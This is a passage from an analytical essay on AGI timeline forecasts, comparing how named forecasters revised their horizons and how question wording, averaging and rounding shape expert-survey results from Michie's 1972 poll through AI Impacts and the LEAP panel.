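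So he shortened his horizon even though the main thing he says is missing has not been found. This counts against the simplest version of the pathway reading, in which forecasters change their horizons when someone finds a missing piece. He may have shortened his because he became more confident that somebody will find the piece soon, but he has said little in public about why. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck. If he meant it, he thinks most of the remaining work is grind, in Armstrong and Sotala's sense, which would justify a short horizon.

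As another reason, 澎湃新闻 cites the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and says its software is more than twice as accurate on the hardest cases as AlphaFold 3, an earlier system for predicting molecular structures. This is weak evidence for AGI, since a system can get much better at designing drugs without becoming more general. According to 程, Hassabis dismisses high scores on narrow tests as just optimisation. A reporter seems to have attached this reason to his forecast afterwards.

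### Patel and the mathematics results

Dwarkesh Patel's horizon has changed more than Hassabis's, and he has written about why. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

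Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind most. In 2023, he recalls, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies mostly care whether a new method makes a model better. A machine that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could help those companies a great deal without producing a theory. He mentions a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, since they already had its main components.

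Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. This is a good reply for well-defined problems. But a computer can check a proof automatically, while an idea for training a large model may need an expensive experiment, so the speed of progress in mathematics may not carry over to AI research.

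He also cites direct measurements. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest users among the researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to over $7,000 during the summer. The last two figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they progress. If "the better part of a decade" meant eight years at the old pace, the doubling METR found would alone shorten it to four, ending in 2030, which is most of the way to Patel's new date. His earliest dates depend on the pace continuing to increase.

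None of this supplied the missing pieces that Patel and Karpathy had discussed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) points out that he had argued for a year and a half that poor learning abilities hold models back. He still thinks it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, but he now thinks that machines that do AI research as well as the best people could find the missing pieces.

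His revision therefore fits the pathway reading better than Legg's steady date does, because his horizon shortened as soon as he saw a route. It also fits an ordinary estimate of timing. With a constant hazard rate, his 60% by 2040 implied a little over a 25% chance by the end of 2030. If he had something like that in mind, the results of 2026 made a date he already thought possible go from unlikely to likely. He gave no figure for 2030 at the time, so we can't check this.

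### Erdil's doubt about the feedback loop

Ege Erdil had access to much the same news but changed his forecast less. In 2025, on a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which more horsepower mattered but so did the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. On this view, very capable AI will transform the economy only once many other things have changed too. Erdil also gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, as a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue suggested. At a constant hazard rate, that implies a median of about 19 years, or 2044, so the "30 years" in the title is a poor guide to when he expected AI to do all remote work.

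Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026 in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. By then, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. As with Karpathy, the introduction states his forecast more firmly than he did. It gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert. In the transcript, he says "maybe 10-20%" over the next three years, a period that runs almost to the end of 2029. Spread evenly over that period, his range would give about 7 to 14% before 2029.

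Erdil's reason is doubt about how far AI can keep improving itself by improving AI research. A better AI could use the same chips and data more efficiently to build a still better one, and this loop might produce ten years of progress in six months or run out after a small gain. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Kokotajlo thinks the loop will more likely than not cause an explosion of progress within the period.

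Yudkowsky's conference panel couldn't give an answer like this. Erdil has a long horizon, puts a probability on its early end, and can say what would have to happen for AGI to come early. His numbers are also roughly consistent, since a constant hazard rate with a median 14 years away gives about a 14% chance in the first three years. He also makes predictions for 2027 that anyone can check in a year, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

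Erdil, Hassabis and Legg all work at Google DeepMind. If all three know roughly what their employer's unreleased systems can do, inside knowledge doesn't explain why Erdil says 2040 and the other two say 2029 or sooner. Part of the gap arises because they are forecasting different events. Full automation includes physical work, which minimal AGI needn't include.

### The six compared

| Forecaster | Horizon in years | Does it fall by a year each year? | Does it follow the missing pieces? | Is it round? |
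|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 30 (1999), 3 (2026) | Yes | No, a computing trend | Only at the start |
| Legg | 16 to 19 (2009), 3 (2025) | Nearly | No | No |
| Karpathy | 10 (2025) | One statement can't show it | Loosely, through how hard they feel | Yes |
| Hassabis | 3 to 5 (2025), 2 to 3 (2026) | Overall, but unevenly | No, originality is still missing | No, a narrow range |
| Patel | Most of a decade, then up to 4 (both 2026) | No, it dropped within months | No, he sees a way to get them found | Yes, "by 2030" |
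| Erdil | About 19 (2025, inferred), 14 (2026) | Faster, if the events are comparable | No, it depends on the feedback loop | Yes, "2040" |

None of the six has behaved like Ben, although the public predictions as a group resembled his. Famous forecasters may be unusual in this, because an interviewer is likely to remind someone like Legg of what he said in 2009. A less well-known researcher who once said "20 years" on a panel can repeat it without anyone noticing.

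The six also didn't get their numbers by estimating how long each missing piece would take and adding up the results. Karpathy came closest to listing the pieces, but he chose his number by feel. For him and Patel, the horizon seems to reflect how confident they are that the obstacles will be overcome, even if they don't know how.

Legg's date, 2028, will arrive first. He gives only an even chance that minimal AGI will exist by then, so he wouldn't be discredited if it didn't. He would, however, soon have to choose a new date for the first time since 1999, and his reasons have been on record from the start.

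## How question wording moves AI researchers' answers

Kurzweil, Karpathy and the others chose their own words, but in a survey the question writer chooses the event, and often the years or probabilities too. Surveyors have asked researchers nearly the same question about human-level AI in several ways, and the answers are decades apart. In the largest of these surveys, surveyors assigned the wordings at random, so the gaps can't be due to optimists and pessimists answering different questions.

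### Michie's five options

The earliest known survey about human-level AI was a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which Michie (1973) describes in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The poll included a question about how many years it would take to get a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Respondents apparently couldn't write in their own number. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers and what seem to be only five options. The three longest were 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, and hardly anyone chose the two shorter ones.

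Muehlhauser reports that 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 years, or roughly 17, 20 and 26 people. The answers cluster at 20 and 50 years because respondents had no options in between, so they are not evidence that researchers in 1972 preferred round horizons.

The meaning of the 50-year option is also unclear. Muehlhauser treats it as a ceiling, covering everything from 20 to 50 years, while AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* treats it as an estimate of 50. Someone who expected to wait 25 years would have chosen "50" on the first interpretation and probably "20" on the second. The median respondent chose 50 years, which Grace compares with medians of 30 to 40 years in almost all later surveys. She concludes that AI researchers had stopped being wildly optimistic by 1972, and that they didn't just say "twenty years" every year. If 50 was a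 ceiling, the median estimate was nearer 40 years and the researchers of 1972 were about as optimistic as later ones, though her conclusion about "twenty years" still holds.

Like some other early surveys, the poll apparently didn't ask for probabilities, so "50 years" may not have been anyone's median.

Michie thought that such forecasts had no objective basis and that one could only record opinions. But the same article lists seven things that a minimal "working model" of an intelligent system should be able to do, such as making plans and recovering when they fail. Each of the seven already existed in some experimental system, though researchers understood one of them, generalising from examples, much less well than the rest. Michie wrote that complete working models of the most primitive kind seemed "not very far off", but he gave no number of years. He left the time from there to near-human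 intelligence as a separate topic. The poll produced estimates in years for the whole period up to near-human intelligence, without a comparable list of abilities.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted. The journal version came out in October 2025, but its forecasts date from 2023.

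The headline dates are calculated in three steps. First, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for an event. Half the respondents, chosen at random, answer a fixed-years question, giving the probability that the event will happen within each of three set periods. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the periods are 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most of the other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was a mistake in an early wave, and the team kept it so that the waves would match.) The other half answer a fixed-probabilities question, giving the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

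Second, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs. They use the gamma distribution, whose density is

$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

Here $k$ sets the curve's shape and $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis. When $k=1$, the hazard rate is constant, as with the die. If $F(t)$ is the curve's probability of arrival within $t$ years and $(t_i,p_i)$ are the person's answers, the analysts choose $k$ and $\theta$ to minimize $\sum_i (p_i-F(t_i))^2$.

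A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the worst fits match two of the answers but miss the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that go through every answer, the overall result barely changed.

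Third, the analysts average everyone's curves, year by year:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j(t)$$

The reported date is the year this average reaches 50%. For HLMI in the 2023 wave, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The average forecast can reach 50% before most researchers' own forecasts do, so "2047" may not be the typical researcher's median. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 28%. The average is 51%, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. The middle answer is 30%. Adamczewski prefers to use the middle answer, with "very low" confidence that it's an improvement, and is much surer that any summary should show how widely people disagree. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles were 7 and 50 years away. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked some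 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI's timing, 44% said "Not much".

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

People who got the fixed-probabilities question implied a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while those who got the fixed-years question implied 34 years. The raw answers that Adamczewski lists, before any curve fitting, show the same gap of about a factor of two.

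| What the question asked | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

When researchers had to name a horizon for an even chance of HLMI, the median answer was exactly 20 years. All six medians are round, as are nearly all the 15th and 85th percentiles, so many researchers must have given the same round numbers. The anonymised data are public, and counting the answers of exactly 20 or 50 would show how common this was. The fixed-years answers have a similar problem. The median for the longest period was exactly 50%, and some people who gave that answer may have meant that they had no idea. Answers this coarse are precise enough to interpret a difference between 20 and 40 years, but not one between 17 and 20.

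Psychologists have compared the two formats on other topics. In 1999 Peter Juslin and colleagues reported that people are much more overconfident when they produce a range for a stated probability than when they judge the probability of a stated range. This effect doesn't seem to explain the gap between the AI researchers' answers, because it should have squeezed the fixed-probabilities answers together. In both formats the wait for a 50% chance is four times the wait for a 10% chance, 20 years against 5 with fixed probabilities and 40 against 10 with fixed years. The fixed-years group's curve is further away but has the same shape, as far as one can tell from medians.

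Another possible cause is doubt about whether HLMI will come at all. The fixed-probabilities question asks for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely, which more or less assumes that it will arrive. Someone who doubts this can write "never", but fewer than one person in 200 can have done so, because the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years and the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years. A fixed-years question lets a doubter give low probabilities instead.

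This would explain the numbers quite well. Suppose everyone thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of ever arriving, with a median arrival time of 20 years if it does arrive. People asked to name a year might forget their doubt that it will arrive at all and say "20 years". People asked for the chance of arrival within 20 years would include that doubt and say $0.6\times50\%=30\%$, which is the median answer in the table.

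However, the gap also appears for the job of retail salesperson, where few respondents doubted that machines would eventually be able to take over, so such doubt can't explain much of it. People in the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 90% that machines could fully take over the job within 50 years, and more than a quarter said 100%. But only half of them thought the chance would be above 50% by 2043, whereas about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or earlier as the year it would reach 50%.

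The remaining explanation is the numbers in the question itself. A researcher who has never thought about the date may take 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the sensible range and spread her probabilities across it. A researcher in the other group must first name a year for a 10% chance. Five years sounds about right for something unlikely but possible, and if she works upwards from there, she may stop at 20 before she has gone far enough. The simplest test would be to offer a third group 5, 10 and 20 years. If their implied median came out well below 34 years, the offered years must be influencing the answers.

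Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. An experiment that Ali Abbas and colleagues published in 2008 slightly favoured questions that fix the values and ask for probabilities, the format that gives 34 years here. But AI has since progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, so the other format may turn out to have given the more accurate date.

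### Every task or every occupation

Changing the answer format shifts the forecast by 17 years, and changing the event from "every task" to "every occupation" shifts it by 69. In the 2023 wave, the date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2116, compared with 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 waves too. In the raw fixed-years answers, the median chance of the event happening within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The two events are nearly the same as defined, so their dates should be close together.

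Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That difference can't explain much of the gap. To cut 30% to 2% by itself, disruption would have to prevent HLMI in 14 of every 15 cases in which it would otherwise have arrived within 20 years.

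Respondents who answered about FAOL had just estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They had also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and given a date for it. So when they reached "all occupations", they had already considered a hard case and given a date that FAOL could hardly precede. Respondents asked about HLMI read "every task" without having to think of any particular task. The work most often named as the last to be automated was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many respondents seem to have thought of jobs much like their own.

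But question order can't be the whole explanation, because some of the single jobs already had late dates. In the averaged forecasts, machines can do every task before they can replace surgeons, and replace surgeons before they can replace AI researchers. Respondents answered the surgeon question before they had to think of the last occupation to be automated. Apparently the word "surgeon" makes people think of hands, patients and emergencies in a way that "every task" doesn't, although surgery is made up of tasks. I think this is the most telling comparison in the survey, because it suggests that many people who gave a date for HLMI had a general idea of very capable AI in mind and hadn't checked it against the definition.

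Respondents may also have misread the questions. Grace and colleagues watched people answer draft versions and thought that some might count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a "task". They thought others might take full automation to mean that employers have replaced every worker, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

Averaging also affects the FAOL dates. According to Adamczewski, opinion on FAOL is extremely polarised, with the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The average therefore reaches 50% at a date that neither group expects. The few people with enormous horizons stretch the rest of the curve, so the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski instead pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the middle curve, which gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling at least stops people from quoting whichever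 date they prefer, which in practice has been the HLMI date far more often. But the 2073 date depends on treating two contradictory answers as equally good measurements of one event.

Superforecasters are also sensitive to definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a forecasting tournament on existential risks, they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labor or to have comparably profound effects. Part of this gap is legitimate because the definitions describe different events. It is much harder to justify any of the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) in this way.

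### Extrapolating from past progress

Respondents also reported which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how many years, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The analysts used these answers to project when each area would reach human level, assuming that progress continued at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked directly and far below the 93 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

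The 19-year estimate may be too long. The paper's formula divides years worked by the fraction of the distance covered in that time, which gives the total time, including the years already worked. Someone who has seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would get 20 years, but only 15 of those remain. If the analysts used the formula as written, the typical remaining wait is nearer 14 years, since respondents had worked in their areas for a median of five. The wait may be shorter still because progress had sped up. In 2023, 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half.

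This method divides the remaining work by a rate of progress, which one can do when only what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind" is left. It assumes that the present direction leads to human level. It also forecasts single areas, such as speech recognition, and nobody knows how many of them must reach human level before machines can do everything. Even so, a researcher who expects her own field to reach human level in 15 to 20 years but puts FAOL in the next century must think other fields are much further behind, and AI researchers can't all be right about that.

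### Three waves

The team has kept the main questions almost identical, so the waves show how the horizons change.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | Horizon | 50% chance of FAOL | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, so the horizon shrank by seven years while six years passed. As a group, researchers behaved much like Anna, who always says 2045. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months between the second and third waves. The third wave drew on six venues instead of two, but people from the original two gave almost the same HLMI dates as everyone else, so the new venues didn't cause the shift.

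The horizon looks more constant over a longer period. The median respondent in Michie's 1972 poll chose 50 years, and the 2016 wave's forecast was 45. Over those 44 years, the horizon shrank by five years while the forecast date moved from 2022 to 2061. The comparison is loose because the 2016 survey asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a higher bar than the adult human intelligence in Michie's poll, and the two surveys combined their answers differently. Still, the field as a whole was closer to Ben, who always says "20 years", though its number was nearer 50.

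The pathway reading roughly predicts a horizon that hardly moves for decades and then drops by more than a third in about a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two waves, and many researchers may have seen a route to general AI for the first time. But someone carefully estimating dates would have reacted to the same news, and Grace and colleagues report people's numbers but not their reasons. The predicted date also held steady between 2016 and 2022, which counts against the pure form of the pathway reading. If people had meant "no route yet", their horizon should have stayed at 45 years.

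Other answers in the survey help a little. If researchers had concluded that AI was simply progressing faster, their dates for particular tasks should have moved earlier too. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. But proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals was expected to take about two decades. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities question, the date for that task didn't move, though the margin of error was about seven years either way. In the same group, the HLMI date moved more than 12 years earlier, and the date for automating AI researchers' own jobs moved about 22 years earlier.

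The HLMI and FAOL horizons also shrank by nearly the same proportion, 37% and 35%, even though the FAOL horizon was almost four times as long. This makes more sense if respondents had a general feeling of how far away advanced AI was, felt it was closer after the news of 2023, and converted that feeling into a number of years that depended on each question's wording. If they had worked out each date from what AI still lacked, the similar proportions would be a coincidence.

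If researchers' horizons depend on how much of the remaining work they can foresee, we would also expect the most experienced or most successful to answer differently. Neither time in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to HLMI dates, although these comparisons involved only a few hundred people. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia, however, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and it seems unlikely that they could foresee enough extra work to explain that gap.

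The fourth wave should show whether the fall continued. AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted in October 2025, that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but its blog still showed none in January 2026. If the new forecast for HLMI is again close to 2047, the drop in 2023 was a single reaction to a surprising year. A second large drop would suggest that researchers hadn't allowed for further surprises, which a consistent forecaster would have done.

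### A forecast that fell due early

None of the forecast dates for HLMI or FAOL has arrived, but another of the survey's long horizons can already be checked. In 2023 the team added a milestone in which an AI system is given a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that the averaged forecast reached 50% after 27 years, in 2050, the longest horizon for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

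On 8 September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The dispute affects whether the result met the survey's condition about human input, and so whether it was exactly the milestone that respondents considered. Either way, their forecast was much too late, because in 2023 they expected to wait decades for anything of the kind.

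At a constant hazard rate, a median forecast of 27 years implies about a 7% chance of arrival within three years. The forecasters were therefore either unlucky or too pessimistic, and one event isn't enough to tell which. This is also the most spectacular case, and choosing it afterwards repeats the mistake of collecting only failed predictions, such as Wilbur Wright's. All six tasks with horizons longer than ten years would be a fairer sample.

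| Task | Horizon in 2023 | Chance within 3 years at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 years | 16% |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 years | 16% |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 years | 12% |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 years | 10% |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 years | 9% |
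| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | 27 years | 7% |

The chances add up to 0.7, so about one of the six should have become feasible by late 2026. If only the last one has, the group's long horizons were reasonable but wrong about which task would come first. If two or three of the others have also become feasible, the horizons were too long. The theorem milestone is probably the next to check, though it requires the system to routinely come up with its own theorems, which is more than solving a famous problem that somebody else has stated.

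The mathematics forecast also gives some idea of how little researchers knew about how AI would get there. Grace and colleagues mention a review of AI's progress that, as late as April 2024, still placed AI behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who answered in October 2023 had seen neither that medal nor anything else that looked like a first step towards solving an unsolved problem. The answer "27 years" can fairly be read as saying so, but it was a poor guide to how long the steps would take once somebody found them.

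## How to read an AGI survey answer

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes per question, so their answers are more considered than those given on a conference panel. The answers still need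 careful reading, and the six steps below apply to most surveys of this kind.

### Identify the event

The Institute didn't ask about AGI itself, but about whether and when most of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that it exists. An answer therefore combines a belief about machines with a belief about panelists. Suppose an expert is 85% sure that AGI will exist before 2100. She thinks there is a 93% chance that the panel would recognise it, and a 5% chance that the panel would announce it by mistake if it didn't exist. Her answer should be

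$$0.85\times0.93+0.15\times0.05\approx0.80$$

The date is affected too, because a majority may take years to agree about a system that is already on sale. Nobody knows who would vote in 2050, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project.

The definition of AGI can also vary within a single source. In the main text of the Institute's post, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile and meet a limit on cost, but a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating nine out of ten, and it could easily take several more years.

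A mistake about another LEAP question shows how misleading a small change in the description of an event can be. In 2025 the Institute gave panelists three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% *chance*.

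The probability of an outcome and the share of the panel expected to choose it are different quantities, as the forum writer titotal explained. In a version of the argument with invented numbers, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is $0.23\times85\%+0.77\times20\%\approx35\%$, while the single most likely share is 20%. The Institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average, so her best answer is 35%. But a panelist who hasn't thought about scoring might well say 20%, and one who misreads the question as asking how likely rapid progress is would say 23%.

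At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The scenario descriptions took up three and a half pages and did not restate the question at the end. titotal concluded that nobody can now tell which question the panelists thought they were answering.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first made the complaint in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, robots could load dishwashers in some homes and AI could do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had to choose this scenario because there was no slower one, and its name may have led others to think they should expect at least that much progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that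 some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The Institute corrected its wording, so the report now gives 23% as a share of panelists. It defended the question because researchers can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario really happened. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but the answer still isn't the expert's own forecast. The Institute also pointed out, correctly, that its main findings rest on many other questions. The AGI question in Wave 8 asks for a probability, so it avoids the worst of this confusion.

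### Separate whether from when

The heading in the Institute's post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition that it occurs before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by the 80% chance of arrival gives the unconditional probability, as in the formula for doubt about whether and when it will arrive.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
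|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall median at about 2057. A smooth curve through the same points would put it roughly a year earlier. On the straight-line estimate, the overall median is about 31 years away, compared with 24 years for the conditional median.

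This calculation treats the medians as if they all came from one person. If they came from different people, the result can be badly wrong.

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 24%. Multiplying the medians works if the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle of both lists. That seems likely to be roughly true, but the Institute could check by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median. Until somebody does so, 2057 is an approximation.

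### Treat a round answer as a range

The 80% and the 2050 are both round numbers. If many experts think in decades, "2050" could mean anything from 2045 to 2055. If they give probabilities in multiples of ten, "80%" could mean anything from 75% to 85%, and that rounding alone puts the overall median anywhere from about 2055 to 2060. With both kinds of rounding, the overall median is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival, with a conditional median of 2047, but a three-year difference is too small to be meaningful given this much rounding.

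The experts' own uncertainty is separate from all of this, and larger. Even if AGI is assumed to arrive, the median expert's middle 50% runs from 2039 to 2065, or 26 years. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the same holds for AGI, the middle 50% of all the experts' combined beliefs would be about $\sqrt2$ times as wide, or 37 years.

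### Look for the other question format

In Wave 8, LEAP panelists named the years by which AGI would reach set probabilities. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, this format gave 17 years, while asking for probabilities by set years gave 34. Asking separately whether AGI will come probably removes only a small part of that gap, so it would be reasonable to expect somewhat later dates if LEAP asked for the chance of AGI by 2035, 2050 and 2075.

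Wave 8 does include a question about a set year, but for a different event. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach level 9 or 10. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 22% chance that it will exist by 2040.

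So experts seem to think that AI is more likely to match agriculture's effect on the world by 2040 than to outperform most professionals at desk work. These answers are consistent because AI could change the world without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI. The 35% is also an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the 22% comes from medians. Still, asking experts more directly whether AI will soon transform society produced a considerably higher number than the "20% by 2039" that someone might have quoted as their view.

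Changing the answer format has had a far bigger effect than this on estimates of very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Institute, respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard notes that the first figure is 750,000 times the second.

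AI Impacts advises caution about this result because, as far as it knows, only one study has found the effect. The two groups also differed in more than the format. Someone who has just read that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000 may feel that extinction should be rarer still, so context could have influenced the low figure as much as the high one. The study gives a reason to distrust small percentages, including a "1%" or "5%" for AGI within two years, but no reason to divide a 40% chance of AGI by 750,000.

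### Follow the same people

A forecast date such as 2057 depends on the definition of AGI, the question format and the method of calculation. If these stay fixed and the same people answer again, much of the error should cancel out when their earlier and later answers are compared. Sarma and colleagues similarly trust the direction in which AGI forecasts have moved more than any particular date. They point out that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because forecasters read one another's numbers.

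In Wave 8, LEAP repeated a question from its opening wave for the first time, the one about the Technological Richter Scale. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These figures cover only people who answered both times, so newcomers can't have caused the change. About three-quarters of them moved by no more than one level, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so many individual answers changed much more than the averages did. The AGI question doesn't yet have a series like this.

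*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey that went back to some of the researchers surveyed in 2016, apparently the first time AI forecasters had been resurveyed. Their predictions for human-level AI had hardly changed, but the 2019 respondents expected AI to reach many narrower milestones sooner than researchers had expected in 2016. The opposite happened in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the HLMI date changed substantially and the task dates barely moved. If researchers were basing their HLMI dates on their task dates, the two should have moved together in at least one of these comparisons.

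### Read the reasons

LEAP's panelists write a few paragraphs explaining their forecasts, and these explanations can reverse the impression a date gives. In Wave 5, the Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. The Institute called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group.

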